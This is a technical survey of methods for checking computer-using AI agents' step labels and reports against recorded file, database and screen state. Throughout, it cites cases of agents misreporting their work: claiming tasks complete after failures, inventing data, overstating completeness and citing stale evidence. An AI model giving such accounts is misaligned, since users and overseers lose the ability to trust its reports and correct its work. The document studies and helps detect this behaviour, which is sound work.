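# Checking the step labels of computer-using AI agents against recorded changes in the environment

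## Step labels, recorded state and the idea of checking one against the other

A computer-using agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. While it works, software logs its clicks, keystrokes and commands. Users see a short list of step labels, such as "Opened the budget spreadsheet" or "Renamed the photo folder", and few read the log itself. A step label is a short natural-language description of one step in the log, written by the agent or a summarizing program.

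People use step labels to judge whether the work is finished and whether they need to intervene. A label such as "Saved the file" reads the same whether or not the file exists, so checking it requires comparing it with a record of the computer's state before and after the step.

### From raw events to a sentence

An agent repeatedly receives a picture of the screen and picks an action. The model in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) receives screenshots and outputs keyboard and mouse events, such as key presses, typing, clicks, drags and scrolls. It can also wait for the screen to update, request another screenshot, ask the user for information, or end the task with a status of success or failure, which it chooses itself. Many agents also write and run programs, so a log may hold shell commands as well as clicks. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared 48 human workers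 with four agent frameworks on 16 work tasks and found that the agents used programs for nearly all the work, even design.

Recorders differ in what else they log. The one in *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) stores time-stamped mouse and keyboard events on Windows, along with the focused window and the state of the interface. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) captured screen video, input signals and the accessibility tree, which is a structured list of on-screen buttons, fields and text used by screen readers and other assistive software. People performed the tasks in these recordings, and a typical task produced thousands of low-level actions.

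Fixed rules first shorten the log of recorded actions. In OpenCUA, they keep only the start and end of each pointer movement, add up consecutive scrolls, join key presses into text and turn Ctrl followed by C into one shortcut. This leaves an average of 18.6 steps per task. Similar rules in the workflow study by Wang and colleagues cut the average human log from 5,831 actions to 981. The agents in that study needed only about 34 actions, partly because one agent action can type an entire file.

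A second round groups actions and names the groups. The workflow study cut each recording where consecutive screenshots differed sharply, then had a language model merge neighbouring pieces that belonged together and write a goal for each resulting piece. For example, adjusting column widths, bolding the header row and adding borders became "apply formatting to data sheet". A reader cannot tell from that label which of the three changes took place.

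Before checking a label, a reviewer also has to establish which events it covers, because those events determine the "before" and "after" states to compare. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 136 errors in which their annotation program and a human annotator had given actions different procedure labels. In 93.4% of these errors, the two had grouped the actions differently. In the rest, they had grouped the actions the same way but named the group differently.

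### An invented example

In the following invented log, the single label "Saved the March invoice to the Finance folder and emailed it to Dana" covers eight events.

| Event | Time | Logged action | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:11 | press Ctrl+Shift+S | document window "Invoice March" |
| 2 | 14:02:15 | type "Finance/Invoice_March.docx" | field "File name" |
| 3 | 14:02:18 | left click at (812, 640) | button "Save" |
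| 4 | 14:02:27 | left click at (96, 171) | button "New message" on a webmail page |
| 5 | 14:02:33 | type "dana", press Enter | field "To" |
| 6 | 14:02:40 | left click at (540, 702) | button "Attach file" |
| 7 | 14:02:46 | type "Finance/Invoice_March.docx", press Enter | file chooser |
| 8 | 14:02:55 | left click at (431, 702) | button "Send" |

The label leaves out the coordinates and the file name, as a summary should. It also implies that the file is now in the folder and that the message has gone to Dana, though no log entry records either. Even the recipient is a guess, because pressing Enter at event 5 accepted whichever contact the address field offered first.

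### Operation, effect and purpose

A label can state an operation (the agent clicked Save), an effect (the file was saved) or a purpose (to prepare the tax return). Ordinary verbs don't clearly separate the first two. "Saved the invoice" may mean that the agent clicked Save or that a saved invoice now exists, and most readers will take it to mean both. The claimed effect is whatever change such a reader would conclude the step had made in the environment.

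Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues made a similar separation in MAP, a scheme for annotating recorded computer use. Its lowest level contains input operations, and the next contains what an operation does and how the interface changes as a result. Higher levels cover methods and goals. Clicking a Save button and pressing Ctrl+S differ at the lowest level but accomplish the same thing. Selecting a check box may be a way to filter products or to complete a form, and the interface record alone is not enough to tell which.

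MAP's consequences are still inferences, because a language model picks them from a fixed list after reading the trace, without seeing screenshots or task outcomes. On average, they matched manual annotation for 87.3% of the actions in a trace. But the annotators also worked from recordings, so the model and an annotator could agree that a file was saved when none was written to disk.

A state check tests a claimed effect directly by comparing it with recorded evidence of the environment. It tests the claimed operation only indirectly, because a new file in the Finance folder could have come from a click on Save, a keyboard shortcut, a shell command or a background synchronization program. It hardly tests the claimed purpose at all, because the same file would appear whether the agent was preparing a tax return, chasing a late payment or tidying up.

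The log, by contrast, is better evidence of what the agent did than of what resulted. Event 3 is good evidence that the agent sent a click to (812, 640), but the click may have landed beside the button, a dialog may have opened to ask about the file format, or the folder may be read-only. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example, in which a click on Save fails, the agent carries on as if it had worked, and the success of the whole task can depend on whether it did.

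Their formal model of computer use distinguishes the state of the computer from the observation, such as a screenshot, that the agent receives. A transition function, T: S × A → Δ(S), gives, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. The log records the action, but the claimed effect is a statement about the next state. Knowing the action makes some next states more likely but rarely leaves only one possible.

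### Snapshots and state diffs

The environment is everything the agent's actions can alter, including files, databases, settings, web pages and accounts on remote servers. Its state is its condition at one moment. Nobody can store the whole state, so a checker works from snapshots, or recorded state. These are stored evidence of some part of the environment at a given time, such as a file listing or a screenshot. A state diff lists what was added, removed or changed between two snapshots. For example, a listing of the Finance folder from before event 1 might contain the January and February invoices, and a listing from after event 3 might contain those two files unchanged plus Invoice_March.docx. The diff would then be one added file.

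A diff covers only what its snapshots cover. Comparing two listings of the Finance folder will not show a change in Dana's mailbox, so an empty diff may mean that nothing changed or that the change happened elsewhere. A diff also misses changes that happen after the second snapshot. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues take their second screenshot three seconds after the action to allow for slow pages, but would miss a change that takes ten seconds.

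Several kinds of evidence can be used to check a step label. Copies of files and databases show what an application has stored. A web page's element tree, from which the browser draws the page, gives the exact text and condition of fields and buttons. Screenshots show what a user could have seen. API responses, which one program returns to another program's request, show what a service reported about that request. Replay, which means running the recorded actions again or playing back recorded inputs, shows what state results.

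A state check can find that the record supports a claimed effect, contradicts it, or leaves it undetermined. The invoice label contains two claimed effects and needs a verdict on each, because a single "correct" for the whole label would hide which parts had not been checked. With only the folder listings, a checker can support the claim that a file with the right name is in the right folder. The checker would have to open the file to see whether it holds the March invoice, and the claim about the email remains undetermined.

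### ANCHOR's check of step descriptions

Programs have captioned recorded actions for some years. *Read It, Don't Watch It* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents CAPdroid, which splits phone recordings of software bugs into taps, scrolls and text inputs and captions each one. *GUI Action Narrator* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of 4,189 captioned recordings of single desktop actions. GPT-4o, the best model tested on them, reached 19.5% accuracy.

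Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, went further and tested descriptions against the record, as part of a pipeline that produces training data for agents. The pipeline takes a successful demonstration, stops it at a promising point and has an agent attempt new tasks from there, so many tasks share the same opening actions. For example, opening the file manager, going to Downloads and clicking report.pdf could be the start of emailing the report, renaming it for an archive or moving it to a project folder. For each pairing of a shared step with a task, a language model receives the task, the history so far and the current screenshot, and proposes ten candidate actions with a short reason for each.

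A second query tests each candidate description. The model receives the description, the recorded action script and the screenshots from before and after the step, and judges whether the description and the record refer to the same interface operation. A candidate passes only if it correctly describes the visible change and agrees with the script. If no candidate passes, the pipeline drops that step from the training data for that task.

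Wei and colleagues don't report how many descriptions were rejected, so the paper gives no error rate for them. Such a count would measure wrong guesses about the next action rather than false accounts of past ones, because the model proposes its candidates without the screenshot that follows the step. The paper does report that human annotators agreed with an automatic verifier in 87 of 100 cases, but that verifier judged whether whole tasks had succeeded.

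Indirect evidence comes from three models trained without the step filters and tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks whose scripts inspect the machine's final state. Without the filters, success rates fell from 20.56% to 19.15%, from 7.94% to 7.01% and from 7.01% to 6.54%. The published rates for each application imply a test set of 214 tasks, so the drops amount to three tasks, two tasks and one task. The comparison also removed a second filter, which screens later steps for stray actions. The results therefore only weakly support the value of the description check, and they do not measure its accuracy.

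A check of this design could handle "Clicked the Save button" for event 3 in the invoice log, but not the full label, because each candidate must describe a single interface action. The check uses only the script and two pictures, so a Save dialog that closes normally would look like a match wherever the file ended up. It can also return only yes or no, not "undetermined". Wang and colleagues use a related check in OpenCUA, where a "reflector" model compares the screenshots around each step and checks whether the generated action description matches the screen and the action code. The agent is not trained on steps that the reflector marks as wrong.

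### Labels, final reports and self-checks

Most experiments on the truthfulness of agents' accounts have tested texts other than step labels. A common choice is the final report, the agent's closing statement about the whole task. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) reads the state of the live machine after the agent has stopped. In one case, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two comparison judges passed the run, but the application's media store showed that the agent's claim of completion was false.

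These findings do not automatically apply to labels. If an agent saves the invoice in the wrong folder, notices and moves it, its final report may be true even though its label for the first save is false. The report can also be false when every label is true, for instance if the user had asked for the April invoice and the agent saved a different one.

Other studies test how an agent checks its last action in order to choose the next one. The step verifier in *EchoPath* (2026) compares screenshots from before and after an action and returns "succeeded", "progressed", "pending" or "blocked". Its instructions forbid inferring success from indirect signs such as an icon in the Dock. An opened Save dialog counts as "progressed". This is sensible for an agent in the middle of a task, but a label reading "Saved the invoice" would be false at that point. *Q-Reflector* (2026) describes a similar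 case on a phone. An agent asked to set the brightness to its minimum scrolled until the Display menu appeared, and the checker approved the step as useful progress although the brightness had not changed.

Self-checks can also classify a successful action as a failure. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked next to the character "2" in a document and a small text cursor appeared there. The checking model did not detect the cursor and classified the click as a failure. The agent repeated the click three more times and never finished the task. A label checker that made the same error would mark a true label as "contradicted".

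There is less work on descriptions written after an action. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues have a model describe what each action changed, based on the screenshots before and after it, and then use the descriptions to pick the best of several attempts at a task. With ten attempts by one model, this gave a success rate of 60.2%, compared with 56.8% when the choice was based on captions of individual screenshots. The comparison shows that the descriptions are useful for choosing between attempts, but it does not measure how many of them are true.

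The workflow study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing labels over grouped logs. A language model judged 92.8% of the labels on human work and 95.6% of those on agent work consistent with the actions beneath them. The same model had written the labels, though its verdicts agreed substantially with human ones (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.637). A label can also be consistent with the actions and still be false. In one run, the label described a script to extract data from five receipts, roughly what the user had asked for, but the agent had made up five entries and exported them to a spreadsheet. A state diff would confirm the new spreadsheet and its five rows, but detecting that the numbers were invented would require comparing them with the receipts.

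## What a step label claims and how the claim can be false

The label "Saved the March invoice to the Finance folder and emailed it to Dana" claims two effects, and each claim can be partly false. The agent could have saved the right file to the wrong folder, or emailed Dana the February invoice. Checking a label therefore starts with splitting it into atomic claims, each small enough to be simply true or false.

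### Splitting a label into atomic claims

For each claimed effect, a checker can ask which object changed, what the change was, what value or quantity resulted, where it happened, how complete it was and under what conditions it holds. Answering these questions for the invoice label gives twelve claims.

| Question | The saved file | The email |
|---|---|---|
| Which object? | The file is the March invoice, not another document with that name | The attachment is the file that the agent just saved |
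| What change? | A new or changed file is on disk | The message has left the account and is not in Drafts |
| What value or quantity? | The amounts and dates match those in the open document | One message went out, with one attachment |
| Where? | The file is in the Finance folder that the user means | The recipient is the Dana whom the user means |
| How completely? | The file has every page and the latest edits | The upload finished before the message went out |
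| Under what conditions? | Colleagues who use the folder can open the file | Dana can open the attachment |

The log shows why it is useful to split the label into separate claims. The agent typed "Finance/Invoice_March.docx" twice, once in the word processor's Save dialog and once in the browser's file chooser. This is a relative path, so each program completes it from whichever folder it has open. If the user has two Finance folders, the agent could save the new invoice in one and attach an old draft from the other. The folder listing would show that an invoice was saved and the mailbox would show that one was sent, but the claim that the attachment is the file just saved would be false.

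Few readers would draw all twelve conclusions from the label, and the last row is the most doubtful. A checker therefore has to decide which claims matter and what evidence each one needs. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that makes both decisions explicit. It gives each claim a set of conditions and specifies, for each condition, the weakest evidence that may settle it and whether the task must meet it to be accepted. The record of the agent's tool calls is the weaker grade of evidence, and it is enough for a condition about the click on Send. A condition about the saved file needs the stronger grade, which is the delivered state itself.

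The conditions φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ for a claim c should together imply the claim (φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ ⇒ c). If all of them could hold while the claim was false, the list is incomplete. For example, conditions on only a file's name and folder would let an empty file pass.

A claim that something changed also needs evidence from before the step. Suppose a label reads "Turned on automatic backup" but backup was already on. A screenshot taken after the step would show backup on, even though the step did not turn it on. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for supervising agents that work through a screen, calls this the no-op loophole. Its verifier looks for visible evidence that the agent made the intended change.

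### Errors that coding agents have made

Documented mistakes follow similar patterns. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines work reports from real conversations between developers and agents that edit and run software. A work report is an agent's complete account of its work at some point in a conversation, rather than a label on a single step.

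One agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. The directory held 10. A state diff would have confirmed the four new files, but checking the total required counting all the files in the directory.

Another agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a software project. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The push succeeded, but it went to the project's main repository, while the pull request used a branch in the contributor's own copy. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

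A third agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check result was also real, but it was for an older version of the software. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

A label can also be false because it says unfinished work is complete or overlooks a condition that a change depends on. One agent had to replace text boxes with a drop-down list. It updated one form and reported that all changes were in place, although separate controls on the same page still used text boxes. Another agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default never applied.

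In all these cases the agent had done real work, and there was evidence for something close to the claim. Such errors are harder to catch than pure invention, because a checker who looks for any sign of success will find the passing tests or the healthy service and stop checking.

Yang and colleagues sorted 339 false or unsupported claims into four categories with eleven subtypes.

| Category | Claims | Subtypes, with number of claims |
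|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Quantities (11), action history (13), check outcomes (21) |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong source (3), wrong object (13), wrong version or state (12) |
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | Overstated completeness (110), conditions not handled (71), intermediate results taken as proof that something works (56) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported causes (25), incorrect technical rules (17) |

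The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to several categories. The miscounted to-do items are an error of quantity, and the healthy older service is an error of version. The push to the wrong repository counts as overstated completeness, because the work had not reached the requested pull request. State checks work better for the first three categories than for the fourth, because a record of what changed rarely shows why a program failed.

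The researchers kept a claim only if a user had challenged it and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. The collection therefore favours errors that users are likely to notice, such as a page that still crashes, over those they are likely to miss, such as a wrong figure in a file that nobody reopens. The 69.3% is the share of overstated success among coding errors that users noticed and agents admitted or corrected. Agents that fill in forms and send messages might choose the wrong recipient or field more often, but this collection cannot show whether they do.

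To measure how common such claims are, the researchers drew a separate random sample of sessions and annotated 435 reports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Sessions were sampled whether or not a claim had been challenged and admitted, but they all came from developers who had chosen to log their sessions in public repositories.

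A report makes more claims than a label, so a rate per report is a poor guide to a rate per label. The study tested its automatic detector on 2,356 of these claims, and the published precision and recall imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. That is not the rate of false claims, because the study counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record could establish.

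One agent, for instance, filtered the output of a code-checking tool down to a line recording that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, then reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had run, but not that it had found no errors. A later check did find a formatting error. If it had found none, the report would have been true but still unsupported when the agent wrote it.

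### Supported, contradicted and undetermined

A state check distinguishes those situations with three verdicts. The first two require the record to establish that the claim is true or that it is false, and the third, "undetermined", means that the record is consistent with either.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that the third verdict, "undetermined", is unavoidable. Let w₁ and w₂ be two possible courses of events that leave the same record, so that r(w₁) = r(w₂). A verdict V depends only on the record, so V(r(w₁)) = V(r(w₂)). Suppose the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, so a rule that never errs must return "undetermined" in both.

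The invoice email is such a case if the record contains only folder listings and a screenshot of the closed message window. The mail service might deliver the message or reject the attachment a minute later, and the record would be the same either way. Even a more capable checker could not tell from this record which had happened.

Yang and colleagues started with 395 real claims and sorted 339 of them. The other 56, about 14%, stayed unresolved because the records did not establish the relevant state of the work. Users had challenged all 56, and the agents had backed down. Counting these claims as supported would have meant accepting claims the agents had withdrawn, but counting them as contradicted would have treated the agents' concessions as proof. An agent may give in to a mistaken objection.

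Merging undetermined labels with either of the other groups also distorts the error rate. Suppose that a checker examines 100 labels and finds 70 supported, 10 contradicted and 20 undetermined. If the supported and contradicted verdicts are correct, the error rate is between 10%, if all the undetermined labels are true, and 30%, if they are all false. Reporting only one of these figures leaves out the uncertainty from the 20 labels that need better evidence.

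Each verdict also requires a different response from the user. If the record contradicts "emailed it to Dana", the user should send the email again. If the claim is undetermined, resending the invoice may lead Dana to pay twice, so the user should check the Sent folder first. If the checker had marked the claim as supported, the user would have no reason to check.

A missing record shows that something did not happen only if the log is complete. Zhao describes an invented company whose policy requires a recorded approval for each external email with an attachment. For one email, the approval log is complete and contains no approval, so the agent broke the policy. For another, the company lost that hour of the log during a storage migration, so the auditor cannot tell whether an approval was recorded. The auditor marks the verdict as undetermined and names the lost log as the record that would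 have settled the question. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) applies the same caution in a checking system. When a claim concerns something missing, the system accepts a pointer to the place where it should be, but does not treat the pointer alone as proof that it is absent.

Demanding separate confirmation of every claim is the opposite mistake. Yang and colleagues did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because it was untested. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file but never looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the file was absent beforehand, the command normally creates it, and the command succeeded. A state check can often settle such a claim by listing the folder after the step. Without that listing, the checker needs a rule, chosen in advance, on whether a command's success counts as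 evidence that it had its normal result.

Checkers who are given "partly true" as a fourth verdict tend to choose it in place of the other three. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared claims in coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions. When they sorted 99 claims into supported, partial and unsupported, 77% of the judgements were "partial", and they went back to a choice between two answers. Splitting a label into atomic claims usually removes the need for a middle verdict, because "partly true" tends to mean that one claim is true and another is false.

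When an interface has room for only one mark per label, the mark should be "contradicted" if the record contradicts any of the claims that matter, "supported" if it supports all of them, and "undetermined" otherwise. Users should still be able to look up the verdict on each claim, since someone who sees "contradicted" next to the invoice label needs to know whether to move a file or write to Dana.

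### Labels about reading, labels about leaving things alone, and vague verbs

The label "Reviewed the contract" does not imply that the contract changed. The state diff will normally be empty whether the agent read every page or never opened the file, so an empty diff is not evidence for or against the label. The log is more useful because it can show whether the agent opened the right document and received the text of every page, through screenshots or a file-reading command.

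If a complete log shows that the agent never opened the contract, the log contradicts the label. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent states that a contract has no automatic-renewal clause without having read it. *FormalJudge* (2026), a system for detecting deception by agents, breaks such cases into yes-or-no questions, including whether the output is presented as based on a file and whether the agent pretends to have a document. A log can show that the agent received the whole text, but not whether it examined the terms carefully. A checker can still compare particular statements about the contract with its text.

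Checking a negative label, which claims that something did not happen, depends on how much the log covers. In the final reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 5.3% of the claims were negative, such as "I did not modify the config". Their matching rule accepts such a claim if no log entry involves the named file. This rule is reasonable for claims about the agent's actions but weaker for claims about effects, because an installer can rewrite a configuration file that no command mentions.

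"Changed nothing else" is even harder to check, because it covers everything outside the intended change. Zhao shows that one authenticated exception is enough to contradict such a claim, while supporting it requires records that would have revealed any exception. The diff covers only the Finance folder, so an altered file there would contradict the label, but finding none would not support it because something outside the folder could have changed.

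The practical solution is to replace "nothing else" with a list of the specific things that stayed the same. *Task-State Governance* names the fields that a task must leave alone and has a verifier confirm, from fresh screenshots, that they still display the same values. For the invoice label, a checker could support "left the January and February invoices unchanged" by comparing earlier and later copies of those files. This narrower wording also reflects more accurately what was checked.

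Vague verbs cause the opposite problem, because almost any record fits them. "Updated the budget" is true if the agent corrected a total, changed a font or added a blank row. "Handled Dana's request" might mean that the agent answered, forwarded, granted or archived it. A checker who reads the diff first and then picks a meaning will nearly always find one that fits. The checker should decide what the label means before reading the diff, using the user's instruction and the rest of the label. If the user asked for a new travel figure of 4,200, "updated the budget" should mean that the saved spreadsheet now has 4,200 in the travel row.

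Rewriting a claim to make it checkable changes its meaning, so the reader needs to see what changed. Zhao starts from a company's statement that "a person approves every external email". The checkable version covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent in March, and only one version of the policy. It also allows a person to approve several documents at once. A verdict on this version is little evidence about emails without attachments. The same applies to labels, so a display should put the verdict next to "travel row contains 4,200" rather than put a tick next to "updated the budget". If neither the instruction nor the label makes the verb specific enough to check, the claim is undetermined and needs a better label rather than more evidence.

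### False labels and incomplete labels

A step label is false if something it states or implies is untrue, and incomplete if it leaves out something that matters. "Saved the invoice" is true but incomplete if saving it also overwrote an earlier version that the user wanted to keep. A checker who tests only the label's claims will miss this omitted effect. To find it, the checker has to compare the environment's state before and after the step (a state diff) and look for changes the label doesn't mention.

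The two faults occur together in cases of partial success. Wang and colleagues define a "state false report" in HINTBench, a set of 596 agent runs for testing how well models find unsafe steps. In a state false report, the agent reports success or completion after a tool or the environment has returned failure, incompletion, partial completion or an unknown outcome. In one of their examples, three files upload and two fail, but the agent reports that all five are uploaded.

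Small differences in wording can change whether a label is true. If an agent tries to upload five files and two uploads fail, "Uploaded all five files" is false. "Uploaded the files" is also false if the user asked for five, because a reader will take it to mean all of them. "Uploaded three files" is true but leaves out the two failures. "Uploaded three of the five files; two failed" is true and complete enough to act on.

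The definition also covers reports that may turn out to be true. In one HINTBench run, a request to change a customer's address timed out, so its outcome was unknown, but the agent told the user that the address had been updated. Wang and colleagues count this as an error because the agent had no basis for the statement. A state check instead compares the statement with the address the bank now holds. The claimed effect stays undetermined until someone queries the bank's system, which may show that the agent was right. HINTBench's definitions are clear, but it gives no estimate of how often agents make such reports, since 536 of its 596 runs are synthetic and the rest are reconstructions.

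Summaries normally leave things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that final reports referred to about one logged action in eleven. The median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims, so most actions had to go unmentioned. Many of those actions only read or searched files, so the ratio does not measure how many effects were omitted or how much useful information was lost.

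*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured that loss more directly in a study called CTXGAP. Agents worked on 37 programming tasks in four stages: investigating a problem, fixing it, testing the fix and assessing the remaining risk. After each stage, a language model extracted facts, such as failed attempts and known risks, from the full record of the work and wrote questions about them with reference answers. A model then answered the questions twice, once from the reports the user had received so far and once from the full record.

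Across 4,799 questions, answers based on the reports scored 52.0%, and answers based on the full record scored 92.7%. Partial answers earned half credit, and weights corrected for uneven sampling of different kinds of fact. The gap also appeared in the 30 tasks whose final fix passed hidden tests, where the scores at the last stage were 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record.

One of the lost facts was a risk in Django, a framework for building websites. An agent discovered that, with certain custom user accounts, changing a password and then visiting from another device could cause a server error instead of logging the person out, as the site would have done before. The agent's reports left out that condition, so its user could miss the risk even if everything in the reports was true.

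Readers missed facts more often because a report gave too little detail than because it left the matter out. Two people separately examined 195 of the facts that readers had failed to recover from the reports. One attributed 55.4% of them to too little detail and 42.1% to omission, and the other attributed 59.2% and 33.7%. The margins of error for the first category include 50%, so it is the largest category but may not be a majority. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake version of a database program but did not convey that the agent had written two scripts or what each one did.

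The researchers then tried to repair 99 such reports. Adding another mention of the fact made no detectable difference. Adding evidence from the record raised the score by 18.9 percentage points over the version with only a mention. They could see the reference answers when they selected that evidence, which biases the comparison in its favour. When they excluded cases where its wording closely overlapped with the answer, the gain was still 13.8 points.

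These results depend on the choice of questions. One language model wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading, and its questions may overrepresent details that few users need. Xu and colleagues repeated the whole measurement with a different model and found a gap of 39.8 points, close to the original 40.7. Among 125 questions that two models both judged useful to a supervisor, the gap was 36.1 points. However, the study concerns reports on coding, and its facts include plans and risks as well as changes, so its figures do not measure how often step labels omit effects.

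The finding about detail suggests how to write a label that people can check. "Emailed the invoice" omits the recipient and the file name. "Emailed Finance/Invoice_March.docx to Dana Ortiz" is only slightly longer, and a user can compare it with the Sent folder.

Anyone who scores labels has to count both false claims and missing information, because an agent can reduce one by increasing the other. The label "Worked on some files" is almost never false, but it gives the user very little information. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that claimed to have added an explanatory pop-up in seven places on a page, when one button had received only the supporting code. Withdrawing the whole claim would have removed the error but also hidden the updates the agent had made. A good correction still lists those updates and names the button that needs more work.

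## Checking labels against file-system and database changes

Applications keep saved work in files and databases, so these are often the best places to check a step label. The checker compares snapshots from before (S₀) and after (S₁) the step and removes irrelevant changes such as cache updates. It then tests each claim in the label against the remaining changes.

Snapshots from only the start and end of a task are not enough to check every step label. If an agent saves a draft in one step and deletes it four steps later, the diff between the two snapshots will be empty, even though the label "Saved the draft" was true when the agent wrote it.

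### The invoice example as a diff

In a variant of the invoice log, the agent exports the invoice as a PDF and the label reads "Saved the March invoice as a PDF in the Finance folder". The checker records each file's size and its hash, a short value computed from the contents. Changing even one byte will almost certainly change the hash. The invented records look like this.

| File | Before the step (S₀) | After the step (S₁) |
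|---|---|---|
| Finance/Invoice_February.pdf | 47,902 bytes, hash 19c4… | 47,902 bytes, hash 19c4… |
| Finance/Invoice_March.pdf | 48,210 bytes, hash 7be1… | 51,377 bytes, hash e02d… |
| .cache/thumbnails/5f3a.png | 6,118 bytes, hash a90c… | 6,344 bytes, hash 44d7… |

The February invoice did not change, so the raw diff contains two updated files. One is a thumbnail, a small preview picture that the file manager refreshes automatically. The checker set a rule in advance to remove the thumbnail cache as noise, which leaves one change.

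The checker opens the new Invoice_March.pdf, finds that the billing month is March and that the total matches the original document, and marks the label's claim as supported. But the recorded change also shows that the agent overwrote an existing file with the same name in that folder, which the label omits. The old file may have been an outdated draft or a copy with Dana's signature. Its hash shows only that the contents were different, so the checker can tell the user what was lost only if S₀ includes a copy of the file.

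Comparing file names would have missed the change, because the Finance folder lists the same two names before and after the step.

### A formal test

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) gives a formal version of this procedure. Its benchmark sets agents 224 tasks in replicas of four workplace services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project tracking and Google Calendar. The agents write code that sends requests to these replicas. Each replica keeps its data in a relational database, so a Slack message or a Box folder is a row in a table. The test copies the tables before and after the whole task and compares the copies. It grades tasks rather than step labels, but a checker could make the same comparison before and after a single step.

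For each pair of tables, T_before and T_after, the paper defines three sets of changes:

- Added: Δ_add = T_after \ T_before
- Deleted: Δ_del = T_before \ T_after
- Updated: Δ_mod = {(x, x′) : x.pk = x′.pk and x ≠ x′}

The backslash means "everything in the first table that is not in the second". The primary key, pk, is an identifier that a row keeps when its other fields change, so the test can use it to distinguish an edit from a deletion followed by a creation. The comparison must count a row as added or deleted only when its key is missing from the other table. If the first two formulas compared whole rows, a renamed Slack channel would appear as deleted and added as well as updated.

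The test then compares the diff with a list of assertions. Each assertion has four parts: the type of change (added, deleted or updated), the kind of entity, conditions on its fields, and the expected number of matching changes. A condition can require a field to equal a given value or to contain a given piece of text. For example, one task asks the agent to create a calendar called "Cosmic Voyagers HQ", and an assertion for it could require exactly one added calendar with that title.

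The test ignores fields that change whenever a program updates a row. Pysklo and colleagues give "updated_at" as an example. The list of ignored fields should name particular fields, because a rule that ignored every date and time would also hide the difference between a meeting at 2 p.m. and one at 3 p.m. The checker should settle the list before looking at the diff.

Finally, the test applies a closed-world rule. Let A(τ) be the assertions for task τ and F(τ) its ignored fields. Every change in the diff must either match an assertion in A(τ) or affect only fields in F(τ). Any other change counts as a side effect, and the task fails. If clean(τ) is 1 when there are no side effects and 0 otherwise, the two measures of success are:

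- Pass(τ) = clean(τ) × 1 if every assertion holds, and 0 if any fails
- Score(τ) = clean(τ) × the number of assertions that hold

An agent that makes seven of the eight requested changes scores seven out of eight, but it scores zero if it also deletes an unrelated event.

Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models released in 2025. Without documentation for the services, the best model, DeepSeek-v3.2, earned 88.1% of the available points and passed 76% of the tasks. The worst, Llama 4 Scout, earned 38.0% and passed 29%. The paper doesn't report how often side effects occurred, and readers can't work it out from these results, because a score of zero may mean that the agent achieved nothing or that it did everything requested but also changed something else.

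Two runs show how such a test exposes false reports of success. One task asked for a new Box hub, a shared collection of files, containing all the evaluation results in a certain folder. Claude Haiku 4.5, working without documentation, tried a different Box feature and received empty responses. In its final summary, it still claimed to have created the hub, added eight files and verified the result. The run met none of its eight assertions. In a calendar task, gpt-oss-120b planned to delete a calendar called "Old Courier Shifts", never sent the request and reported that everything was complete. That run scored 87.5%. An assertion that requires one deleted calendar with that name identifies which part of the report was false.

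A label check needs a looser version of the closed-world rule. A benchmark can list every change that a task should make, but nobody expects a label to be that complete. An unexplained change may therefore be an effect that the label omits. It contradicts the label only if the label rules out any other changes.

The rule can also miss an effect that the label omits if that effect is part of a change the rule accepts. The word "saved" fits both a new file and a replaced one, so a fair assertion for the invoice label would accept either an added or an updated Invoice_March.pdf. That assertion would cover the only remaining change in the diff, and the checker would not report the overwritten file. The checker should therefore list every existing file that a step replaces or deletes, whether or not an assertion covers it.

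### Recording changes to files

Agent-Diff can copy every table because its databases are small and belong to the experiment. A real computer may hold millions of files, and there are three common ways to find out which changed.

The simplest method is to compare file listings taken before and after the step. Names, sizes and modification times are quick to collect, but they can miss an edit that leaves the size unchanged if the program also resets the modification time, as some do when they unpack an archive. Hashing the contents catches such edits but requires reading every file in full. Hashes do not cover permissions, so the checker has to record those separately to test a label such as "Made the report read-only".

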